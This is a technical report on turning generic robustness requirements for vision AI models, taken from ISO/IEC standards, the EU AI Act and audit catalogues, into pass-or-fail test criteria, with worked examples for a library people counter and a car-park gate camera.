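# Deriving test criteria for the robustness of a vision AI model, from requirement to operation

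## What robustness means for a vision model, and the phases in which it is checked

Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change. A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that extracts information from images, such as which road sign is shown or where the pedestrians are. Most of the changes it faces come from conditions that degrade the image, such as rain, darkness, blur or dirt on the lens, but occasionally they come from someone who wants the model to fail. The robustness requirements in laws and technical standards are general. Anyone testing a model for a specific job needs to turn them into criteria that the model can pass or fail, and decide at which points in the model's life to check them.

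Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish AI standards together. Their ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of assessment methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods, which measure a model on data. Part 3 is a draft. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's catalogue listed the vote on it as closed but the standard as still under development, so details may change.

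### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. In part 2, ISO/IEC describes an image classifier as a mathematical function that takes pixel intensities and computes a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as car or airplane. The classifier then outputs the label with the highest probability. Other vision models return boxes around objects, a label for each pixel, or a count, but their input is the same grid of numbers, and they have no other information about the scene. Fog narrows the range of those numbers, glare raises a patch of them to 255 and erases the detail there, and a smear on the lens blurs the same region of every frame. A person looking at the picture makes allowances for these effects, but a model does so only as far as its training has prepared it.

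Testers cannot try every possible input, because an image of n pixels can take 256³ⁿ different forms. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that number has more than 362,000 digits. They work with samples instead, so the results depend heavily on where the sample comes from. Developers usually collect one body of images, train on most of it and hold back the rest as a test set. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, asks in its report on testing machine-learning systems that the test data be selected independently of the training data but from "the same probability distribution". This is the right way to find out whether the model has learned something general or merely memorised its training images, but a poor way to find out how it handles fog. If the photographers went out only on clear days, both sets show only clear days. Even having some foggy images in the test set hardly helps, because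 a model that gets all 100 foggy images wrong and the other 9,900 images right still has an accuracy of 99%.

Good test accuracy is not evidence of whether a model will work or fail in fog when the test images contain barely any. The model's own probabilities are not a reliable warning either because, as ETSI points out, a network can be uncertain even when it assigns a high probability to its answer.

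### Robustness and accuracy

In part 1, ISO/IEC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and the draft of part 3 repeats the definition. "Performance" here means how well the system does its task, not how fast it runs. A note to the definition extends it to hardware failure and similar problems, although the document is mainly about changed inputs. ISO/IEC 25059, a related standard on software quality, uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance" in its definition, as quoted by the software quality website arc42.

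Taken literally, "any circumstances" is untestable. For example, a camera cannot count people with its lens cap on. In part 3, ISO/IEC narrows the phrase in practice by requiring anyone who runs a statistical assessment to state which circumstances it covers. Each of these circumstances is a perturbation, which is a change to the input or its conditions that the model may meet, such as rain or deliberate manipulation.

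One can measure robustness to a given perturbation as a performance drop, the difference between performance under normal conditions and performance under the perturbation. Suppose model A is right on 98% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones, a drop of 28 percentage points, while model B is right on 92% and 90%, a drop of 2. Model B is more robust to fog, although A is more accurate in clear weather. A third model that is right half the time in any weather would have no drop, but it would be too inaccurate to be useful. A small drop is therefore meaningful only if the model also meets a minimum level of performance.

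Keeping performance can also mean either that the output should stay exactly the same under the perturbation, which ISO/IEC calls stability, or that it may change only within a limit. A stable model can still be wrong, as with a people counter that reports zero for every frame.

The draft of part 3 makes a finer and harder-to-apply distinction between performance analysis and robustness assessment. In ISO/IEC's terms, performance analysis measures accuracy separately on images with and without some feature, in order to understand or improve the model. Robustness assessment measures the response to an undesirable condition. The calculation can be identical and only the purpose differs, so comparing accuracy on people with and without umbrellas could be either. ETSI uses "robustness" more broadly, to include stability under changes in the training data and training settings. This report uses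 the narrower sense, which concerns what happens to a finished model when its inputs or conditions change.

### Natural and adversarial perturbations

In part 2, ISO/IEC distinguishes natural changes in conditions from adversarial ones. It gives the example of a medical scanner, where two images of the same patient differ because the patient has turned slightly, the light in the room has changed, or an object casts a reflection. For the cameras of a self-driving car, it lists weather, pollution and lighting. Someone designs an adversarial perturbation to make the model produce a wrong answer, and the change to the image can be slight.

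Natural disturbances such as fog and deliberate attacks call for different tests. Fog occurs with some frequency, so a tester can collect foggy images and report the share that the model gets right. An attacker searches for an image that the model gets wrong, and average performance under random noise is a poor predictor of the outcome of that search. Weaknesses to attacks are also harder to fix, and ISO/IEC acknowledges in part 1 that the known measures against adversarial examples work only to a certain degree.

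### The domain of use

Whether fog is a fair test depends on what the model is for. The domain of use is the bounded set of conditions and inputs for which the developer intends the model. In part 2, ISO/IEC requires clearly defined attributes to describe this domain. Its example for face capture specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible, and a camera at face height for the best results. Performance degrades as the view moves beyond 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. The example is worth copying because an outsider could use it to decide whether an image belongs in the domain.

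In-domain robustness concerns special or rare conditions within the domain's bounds. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs that the developer never meant the model to handle, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. In part 3, ISO/IEC illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone are in-domain, while Austrian German is out of domain, as is a population of 80% male speakers if the intended one was evenly split. Adversarial robustness counts as in-domain, which makes sense for vision too, because a manipulated picture of a person in a doorway still shows a person in a doorway, and the correct count of people is the same.

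The draft is not quite consistent about which conditions count as in-domain. Its explanation of performance drops equates expected conditions with in-domain ones and unexpected conditions with out-of-domain ones, so a rare downpour could fall outside the domain of a street camera. The more workable rule is that a condition is in-domain if the description of the domain includes it, however rarely it occurs.

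An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data with which developers built and tested the model. The draft uses the term for everything outside the intended domain, but an input can be out of distribution and still inside the domain. This happens with a foggy image if the domain of use includes fog and the developers never collected any foggy images. The customer can rightly expect a correct answer for that image, even though the developers did not prepare the model for it.

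Requiring a correct answer may be unreasonable for inputs that really are outside the domain. ISO/IEC allows for robustness by organisational means, where the system detects that something is wrong and hands control to an operator. The test then checks whether the system detects the problem.

### From requirement to test criterion

A generic requirement is written for many systems and gives no values for a particular use. A use-case requirement restates it for one system, one task and one domain of use. A test criterion is a statement that the model can pass or fail. It gives the condition, the metric, the test procedure and the threshold, which is the value, fixed before the test, that separates pass from fail. Engineers in other fields also derive specific requirements from general ones. For machine learning, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019)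 gives the example of a self-driving car for the United Kingdom, whose high-level requirements yield the requirements for the model that classifies British road signs.

A smaller, invented example is a camera that counts people at the west entrance of a library. The generic requirement, "the system shall be robust", is too vague for any system to fail. The use-case requirement might read: "The camera shall count people entering and leaving during opening hours, including when low sun shines through the glass doors." This narrows the conditions to test. For example, rain on the lens is irrelevant because the camera hangs indoors. One criterion under this requirement could look as follows.

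| Part of the criterion | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | Low sun in the frame, at this entrance |
| Metric | Share of passages that the model counts once and in the right direction |
| Threshold | At least 95% in low sun, and at most 3 percentage points below the share in ordinary daylight |
| Test procedure | Run the final model on 400 recorded passages in each condition, none of them from the training recordings |

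Suppose the model correctly counts 392 of the 400 passages in daylight (98%) and 384 of the 400 in low sun (96%). Accuracy drops by 2 points, and the model passes. With 376 correct in low sun (94%), the drop would have been 4 points, and the model would have failed both the accuracy criterion and the limit on the drop.

Every step in this chain contains a decision that the test cannot check. Somebody decided that low sun matters, that 400 passages are enough and that a loss of 3 points is tolerable. If the list of conditions leaves out the evenings when half the ceiling lights are off, the model can meet every criterion and the library can still get inaccurate counts.

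### Life-cycle stages, and two words for checking

ISO/IEC 22989 is the standard for AI concepts and terms. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989* (2023), the British edition, has eight life-cycle stages:

1. inception
2. design and development
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuous validation
7. re-evaluation
8. retirement

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lists seven stages, because it reserves continuous validation for models that keep learning after release. Teams can return to earlier stages. For example, a team that finds a weakness in stage 3 goes back to stage 2.

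This list puts verification and validation in one stage, but many engineers treat them as separate jobs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 5338* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international standard on AI life-cycle processes, also defines them separately. Verification provides objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation provides objective evidence that the system, when in use, achieves its intended use in its intended environment, and the stakeholders have to ratify it.

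The separation is worth keeping for robustness. From here on, verification means checking that the model meets its stated criteria, and validation means checking that the criteria and tests fit the intended real use. Verification can succeed where validation would fail. Suppose the testers of the library camera recorded all their low-sun passages in June, when the sun is low only late in the evening and visitors arrive one at a time. The model passes, and the verification is sound. But in December the sun is low all afternoon, when whole school classes come through the door. The test did not represent this use, and recording more passages in June would not have revealed the problem.

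Machine-learning developers use "validation" in yet another sense. Ashmore and colleagues explain that it refers to the frequent evaluation of a model during training, which the development team carries out to adjust the training algorithm. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether the system satisfies its users' needs. A good score on a "validation set" is therefore a development result and does not show whether the tests resemble the library in December.

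Operation and monitoring is the phase after release, in which people use the system and somebody watches its behaviour and inputs for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition calls a change in the inputs data drift and a change in the desired output concept drift. New lamps over the library door would cause data drift. If the library stops counting its own staff as visitors, that is concept drift, because the images stay the same but some of the correct answers change. Both kinds of drift can affect a model that no longer learns, so the same standard, unlike the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, also applies continuous validation to models that stay fixed after release.

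## Where generic robustness requirements come from

The requirement that a system "shall be robust" can come from a law, a technical standard, an audit catalogue or a customer's contract. It makes sense to check them in that order, because a law binds the developer whatever the contract says, and many contracts only refer to a standard. For the library camera, the requirement comes from the contract, because the EU's legal robustness requirement covers only high-risk systems, and counting visitors without identifying them is not a high-risk use. But the developer of a camera that recognises people's faces from a distance has to start with the law.

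### What Article 15 demands

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a system is broadly high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, as remote biometric identification does, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the product safety laws in Annex I. Article 15, which has five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers robustness among other subjects.

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to manipulate the system, including with adversarial examples.

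For a vision model, fog and a dirty lens therefore fall under paragraph 4, while a sticker meant to make a stop sign unreadable to the model falls under paragraph 5. ISO/IEC treats both as robustness, but the Act treats the sticker as a cybersecurity problem, so someone who searches the Act only for "robustness" will miss the requirement that covers such attacks.

The article lists no weather conditions and sets no robustness metric or threshold. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would be impossible to satisfy, since a developer can nearly always add another camera or more foggy training images. "Appropriate" is more workable, but somebody has to decide what is appropriate. Paragraph 2 only obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence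 Act*, count such provisions among the Act's legal shortcomings.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test against them. The Act therefore demands a threshold but lets the provider choose it. A wrong choice can lead to fines under Article 99 of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

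### From when, and for whom

In December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. One reason the regulation gives is that the standards meant to help providers comply were late. Copies of the Act from before July 2026 still show the old dates, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page has the new ones.

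Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a provider may keep selling an unchanged camera for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the products listed in Section B of Annex I. The Omnibus moved machinery into this section and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Motor vehicles were in Section B from the start. The developer of a traffic sign classifier for cars should therefore look first at vehicle approval rules and automotive safety standards, and then at the AI Act for an indication of what those rules may later include.

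### The state of the standards

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards under the AI Act, with accuracy and robustness as separate areas. Following such a standard is voluntary. But once the Commission has checked it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding part of the law, unless they can show that it does not.

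No robustness standard has got that far. The closest candidate is the draft European standard (prEN) 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". It is part 2 of a series that DIN, the German standards body, lists as *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the draft is dated January 2027. (The summary in DIN's catalogue describes transparency instead of robustness, apparently by mistake.) DIN also lists a part 4, "Accuracy", and a part 5, "Robustness", on which work began on 4 August 2026. This split matches the Commission's list, but it is unclear from DIN's entries what will happen to part 2. A team building on part 2 now can expect its clauses to move.

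The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is further along but has a different legal standing. Part 1, the overview of methods, has also been adopted as a European document. Part 2, on formal methods, had not been adopted as of November 2025, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). Part 3 was still a draft in June 2026. European adoption alone does not create the legal presumption, and part 1 would be of little use for that purpose anyway, because it describes how to measure robustness but sets no result that a model must reach.

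### How audit catalogues word the requirement

Several organisations have written their own catalogues while the standards are pending. The catalogues differ in how much of the path from "shall be robust" to a test criterion they cover.

The most relevant list of generic requirements for cars comes from a project by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, an abbreviation it shares with the British standards publisher), the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT. According to the project page, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the project aimed to develop generic requirements, test methods and tools for AI in vehicles. It produced a list of 50 requirements. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes how they were derived.

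The team took the AI-relevant parts of existing vehicle safety and security standards and reworded them. The resulting requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Each requirement applies either to the whole vehicle system or to the AI inside it, and has a rating for the four risk levels of ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. These levels run from A to D and depend on how often a hazard can arise, how well people can control it and how badly it can injure them. An auditor can use the ratings to shorten the list of requirements for a low-risk function.

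The team also estimated how much work each requirement makes. The published paper gives these estimates for three of the 50:

| Requirement | Applicability | Effort to make it concrete | Testability | Test procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Complex | Major | High | Metric-based |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent of each other | Simple | Minor | High | Evidence-based |
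| 33: explanations of the model's decisions support a comparison with its design | Complex | Minor | Medium | Both |

All three are "highly recommended" at all four risk levels, so the risk rating does not help to choose between them. The work estimates are more informative. Requirement 30 is nearly ready to use, since an auditor can inspect the datasets for overlap. Requirement 7 is the one about robustness, as its worst cases include weather, lighting and adversarial attacks. It is hard to make concrete because somebody has to decide what the worst case is and how much error is allowed, but testing it is easy after that. I expect the same of most robustness requirements.

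The wording of requirement 7 is better than its explanation. Alagarswamy and colleagues explain that worst-case conditions should leave the system's performance unaffected, which hardly any vision model could achieve in heavy rain. The requirement itself, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error", allows some loss but requires a limit. For the library camera, it could read, "When low sun and a school class coincide, the camera shall miscount at most 5% of passages." The team tried the three requirements on a traffic sign classifier, and a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, is supposed to develop concrete test criteria, according to the trade news site B2B Cyber Security.

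The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, starts from risk instead of a fixed list of requirements. The developer first estimates how much harm a failure could cause and then analyses the risks, with robustness as one risk area under reliability. From these risks the developer derives criteria, with numbers where possible, then documents the measures taken and argues that they satisfy the criteria. This takes longer than ticking off a list, but every criterion comes with a reason. For example, the library should be able to find in the risk analysis why the limit is 5% and not 10%.

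Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, follows the structure of Article 15 in its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop. It divides robustness into reliability, stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability and sensitivity matter most for vision because both concern how far the output may change when the input changes. Reachability concerns systems that act in several steps, such as a robot that must reach a goal without entering a failure state, and does not apply to a people counter.

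AESIA also gives an example that comes close to a test criterion. If a classifier correctly recognises a car, it must still classify every image produced by rotating the original by 5 degrees as a car. This specifies the condition and the pass mark, but the developer still has to add the set of original images, since the result holds only for the images tested, and a reason for choosing 5 degrees. That figure might be sensible for a camera on a mast that sways in the wind but irrelevant for one bolted to a ceiling.

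Fraunhofer FOKUS, another institute in the Fraunhofer group, has turned the law into yes-or-no questions. One question on its *Article 15* page is whether robustness test reports for difficult or imperfect conditions have been completed and recorded. This is useful for finding out whether a provider has tested at all. But a model that failed every test would still pass this check, so it cannot replace a criterion for the model's performance.

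### "Of what" and "to what"

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the vagueness in these documents comes from the concept of robustness itself. In their view, the word has a definite meaning only once someone has specified which aspect of performance should remain stable (robustness *of what*) and which changes it should withstand (robustness *to what*). They therefore do not treat robustness as a fixed property that a system has or lacks.

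The examples for "of what" concern the choice of metric. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may need high recall, meaning that it finds most of them, even if it raises some false alarms. If darkness makes the shoplifting detector miss more thieves but raise fewer false alarms, its recall falls while its precision may rise. Whether it is robust to darkness then depends on which metric matters to the shop.

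Tamponi and colleagues say that the use, the data and the type of model determine which perturbations are relevant, and so answer the "to what" question. They compare two medical studies that both used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. In one, researchers tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies reported the AUROC before and after the change. This metric is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.

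The comparison shows that two similar models can undergo very different robustness tests, but not quite that they needed to. Somebody could manipulate an X-ray too, and tissue images also vary between hospitals. The kidney cancer study took its training and test images from different sources. The researchers chose what to test, and a provider selling a product has the same freedom and a stronger motive to choose the easier test.

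Tamponi and colleagues object to this freedom in horizontal standards, which are written for all kinds of AI systems and all sectors. They expect such standards to leave so much to interpretation that some providers will comply only superficially. They also point out that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards bodies, asks for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. They propose keeping the horizontal standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for each domain that list the relevant perturbations, as well as a public repository of test methods to which providers can contribute. Nobody has tried this arrangement yet, and somebody would need to judge the contributions to the repository.

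### The case for general standards without fixed numbers

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, takes the opposite position in a report that Tamponi and colleagues discuss. It wants a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal ones to be clear and prescriptive enough to use in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

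It is more feasible than they suggest, because a standard can prescribe how a provider must set a threshold without prescribing the threshold itself. Suppose a standard included this requirement: "The provider shall name every condition tested, fix the metric and threshold before the test, and give a reason for each foreseeable condition left out." The requirement contains no number and applies to both a people counter and a cancer detector, yet a provider can clearly fail it. The library camera's developer would fail it by not testing the evenings when half the lights are off and giving no reason for the omission.

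A fixed number, by contrast, would suit few applications. A loss of 3 percentage points in poor light would make the library's visitor statistics slightly wrong, but in a hospital it could lead to missed tumours. Separate standards for each domain would not solve this problem, because the two medical studies involve different risks even though they belong to the same domain. Numbers also go out of date, and if an official standard sets a low threshold, developers may stop improving their models once they reach it.

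*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, by Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that standards set common rules for supporting a claim of robustness, including minimum evidence and reporting, but leave tests and thresholds open to adaptation. Providers would have to justify their choices.

The weakness of this approach is that a provider can give a plausible justification for a poor threshold, and an auditor who has never worked with cameras may accept it. The lists of perturbations that Tamponi and colleagues propose would help, since an auditor with a list for outdoor cameras would notice if the provider had left out glare. A general rule for the procedure can be combined with a specific list of conditions, and neither requires a universal pass mark.

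### What practitioners want an audit to cover

Owotogbe and colleagues base their recommendation on a literature review and a survey, published in October 2026. They searched for research on the robustness and dependability of AI systems, screened 2,890 records and kept 74 studies. From these they derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. By their definition, an audit judges whether all the evidence together supports a claim about the system, which is broader than testing how the system behaves under certain conditions.

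They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the requirements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They received 143 responses and kept 128. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81% were in agreement and 6% in disagreement. For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least three quarters of respondents agreed. The two exceptions, at 72% and 73%, were about prioritizing stakeholders by risk and using training methods that improve robustness.

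The ratings do not settle the dispute over general versus specific standards, because respondents could support both. Standardised metrics received 83% agreement, and adapting the assessment to the domain received 86%. In written comments, several respondents asked for a balance between the two, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems.

There are also reasons to discount the high level of agreement. A statement such as "should check data quality for robustness assessment" is difficult to disagree with, and people with an interest in robustness were more likely to answer. About 40% of respondents had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in an assessment or audit. Above all, the survey measured opinion. Owotogbe and colleagues did not apply the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether using them would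 help auditors find more weaknesses or agree more often.

The comments revealed a gap in the literature-based list. Two respondents pointed out that many systems depend on parts from other companies, which an auditor may be unable to examine. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore added a 44th requirement that the audit identify these external parts, assess what happens if they fail or change, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. Nobody has rated this requirement. The problem could easily affect the library camera. If its manufacturer changes the automatic exposure in a software update, the images in low sun will look different, and the 400 recorded passages will no longer represent what the model receives.

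The study's item on scope is the most useful one for writing a use-case requirement. It covers the claim, the system boundary, the types of disturbance, the possible failures, the setting, the assumptions and a justification for everything excluded. Article 15 contains none of this, so the developer has to supply it from knowledge of the actual use.

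## Describing the use and the conditions the model must withstand

The first refinement turns "shall be robust" into a use-case requirement. The developer names the task and the harm of each kind of error, describes the domain of use, lists the perturbations with a range for each, and records what the list leaves out. The developer sets the pass threshold later, because whether 95% is good enough depends on the conditions and the harm caused by the other 5%.

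The library's people counter is indoors, where it is exposed to too few conditions to illustrate all this. Suppose the library also has a car park with an automatic gate, and a camera that stops the gate from closing when it detects a person in the way.

### The task and the harm of each error

The gate camera can make two kinds of error. If it misses a person, the gate may hit them. If it detects a person who is not there, the gate stays open and a driver has to wait. Missing a person is worse, but false alarms are also a safety risk, because after a week of them the staff may switch the camera off.

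The ranking is less obvious in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The SMIRK team therefore wrote requirements against both errors. In a car without a driver, nobody can compensate for the model's mistakes, so *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives misclassification under attack the worst rating for controllability.

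Errors of the same kind can also differ in harm. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a guide to building safety cases for machine-learning components, gives the example of a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 mph does less harm than reading it as 70 mph, although both count as one error. The task description should name such confusions, or the metric will probably not account for them.

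### Attributes with ranges

The car industry calls the domain of use the operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification for the British publisher BSI, divides the attributes of an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Many of them have units. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux (the unit of illuminance) and night less than 1 lux. For rain, the specification requires a rate in millimetres per hour, along with the time interval and area to which the rate applies. The interval matters because an hour with 10 mm of rain can include a minute at 60 mm/h, and the camera has to work during that minute. However, the specification's own example, a vehicle trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" without giving an interval.

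A separate range for each attribute can describe the domain wrongly, because some attributes depend on others. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with separate lines for speed and rain would permit 70 mph in rain.

The description also needs a rule for anything it does not mention. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, use a restrictive definition, in which only the listed conditions belong to the domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) has the same default, but mentioning an attribute also includes all its unmentioned sub-attributes. If a developer writes "snow" without a limit, the system must therefore also work in a blizzard.

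Experts often leave gaps in these descriptions, especially in the relations between attributes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operating data. Their method places a mathematical "bump" around each recorded combination of values and counts a new combination as inside the domain if the bumps overlap it strongly enough. This can reveal relations that no expert wrote down. But the recordings cover the conditions in which a system has already operated, which may differ from those in which the customer needs it to work. If the gate camera's recordings all date from summer, the derived domain will contain no snow. The method is therefore better for checking an expert's description than for replacing it.

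### Top-down and bottom-up

In the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, ISO/IEC describes two directions for finding perturbations. The top-down process starts with the domain and breaks it down, for example from a vehicle's environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. The bottom-up process starts with perturbations seen in real data, such as failures in the field, and uses them to improve the description of the domain. (In aviation, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, use the same two terms for something else, namely statistical analysis of a trained network and analysis from a physical model.)

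*CV-HAZOP* by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) presents an unusually thorough top-down list. They adapted a method that safety engineers use to search complex systems for hazards. The analyst picks a parameter of some part of the scene or camera and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, combining "light sources", "number" and "more" leads to both an overexposed image and a scene with too few shadows for an algorithm that relies on them. The second effect is easy to overlook without such a procedure. However, Zendel and colleagues report that nine experts needed a year to produce just over 900 entries.

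A top-down list of conditions contains only what somebody thought of. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of a robot car overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this, a tester who works through the requirements will never try it, and the test report will still show every requirement as covered.

Bottom-up derivation can find such omissions, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Drivers will complain about a gate that doesn't close, while a person who jumps out of its way may tell nobody. Field reports therefore tend to include too many false alarms relative to near misses. They also cover few rare events, and there are no reports before the first installation.

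A field failure can also come from a wrong assumption about the surroundings. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an older formula, D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the domain assumptions D hold and the machine meets its specification S, the requirement R follows. Suppose the gate hits somebody on a night when the lamps are out. The camera may have met its specification, but the assumption that the lamps always work was false. Retraining the model on more images with the lamps on would not help. The developer can instead add darkness to the conditions the model must withstand, or make the gate stay open when the lamps fail.

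ISO/IEC recommends the top-down process at inception and expects bottom-up corrections during development. AMLAS likewise requires developers to feed what they learn from the model's outputs back into the safety assessment of the whole system.

### A parameter, a range and a reason

Each perturbation needs a measurable parameter. This can be a physical parameter that describes the scene, such as the rain rate, or an image-level parameter that describes what reaches the model, such as the width of a blur in pixels. Physical parameters are easier to compare with the domain, while image-level ones are easier to apply to existing test images. A developer who uses an image-level parameter should show how it follows from the physical conditions.

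A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 3 cm during an exposure of 1/50 second. If the camera resolves 200 pixels per metre at a distance of 3 m, this movement blurs the person over 6 pixels. At 15 m the camera resolves only 40 pixels per metre, and the blur is 1.2 pixels. A test with 20 pixels of blur would therefore be irrelevant to walkers at this gate, although it might be right for cyclists or a longer exposure.

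The description for the gate camera could look like this, with rain as a one-minute average from a gauge beside the gate:

| Attribute | States to test | Left out, with the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | Dry; rain up to 7.6 mm/h; rain of 7.6 to 50 mm/h; fog with visibility of 50 to 1,000 m; snow with visibility above 500 m | Anything worse: a weather sensor locks the gate open |
| Light at the gate | Above 2,000 lux; 50 to 2,000 lux; 5 to 50 lux (lamps on); below 5 lux (lamps failed) | Nothing |
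| Lens | Clean; water drops on 1 to 20% of the image; dirt on 1 to 20% of the image | More than 20%: the camera reports a fault and the gate stays open |
| Distance to the person | 3 m; 8 m; 15 m | More than 15 m: the gate closes before the person can reach it |

The reasons in the last column are claims that somebody also has to check. For example, if the weather sensor does not work, extreme rain is back in the domain. Skoglund and colleagues recommend keeping the domain description under version control, with the rationale and approval for every change, so that an auditor can see when a condition was removed and who approved the removal.

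### Noise factors and situation coverage

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to derive requirements from a camera's weaknesses. This workshop position paper illustrates the method for car cameras, but it reports no test of a model, and its expert consultation is hypothetical.

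The method starts with noise factors, influences that can degrade the camera's output. Earlier research listed thirty in five groups: variation between individual cameras, change over time, usage, environment, and interactions with other parts of the vehicle. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep the factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that only affect the frame rate or lose frames. That is reasonable for a model that processes single images, but a people counter that tracks someone through a door needs an unbroken sequence, so its developer should put lost frames back on the list. The original list also omits irregular effects such as ghost objects produced by reflections, which a camera facing glass doors will often capture.

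The developer gives each remaining factor a few states. For example, sensor misplacement is true or false, and a lens scratch is absent, low or high. The developer also notes which factors tend to occur together.

The next stage uses situation coverage, which measures what share of the possible situations a set of tests includes. Shahbeigi and colleagues use it to find requirements instead of tests. For each of the five groups, they build a grid in which every row is one combination of states. Removing contradictory rows leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows.

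Removing rows achieves little here. Four of the five groups still have as many rows as multiplying the numbers of states in the published table gives. Only the usage grid shrinks, from 144 rows to 108, the number left after deleting every row with a vehicle impact but no misplaced sensor. The table also links scratches to obstructions and the vehicle's dynamic settings to misplacement. Enforcing all three links strictly would leave 70 rows, but the published grid includes a scratch without an obstruction. Presumably these factors occur together often but not always, in which case keeping the rows is right. The developer should record whether a link means "always" or "often", because only "always" justifies deleting a row.

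The five grids have 252 rows in total, but they combine factors only within a group. A scratched lens belongs to the usage group and low light to the environment group, so no row contains both, even though scratches scatter headlamp light most visibly at night. Combining all five grids would produce about 80.6 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which combinations matter most.

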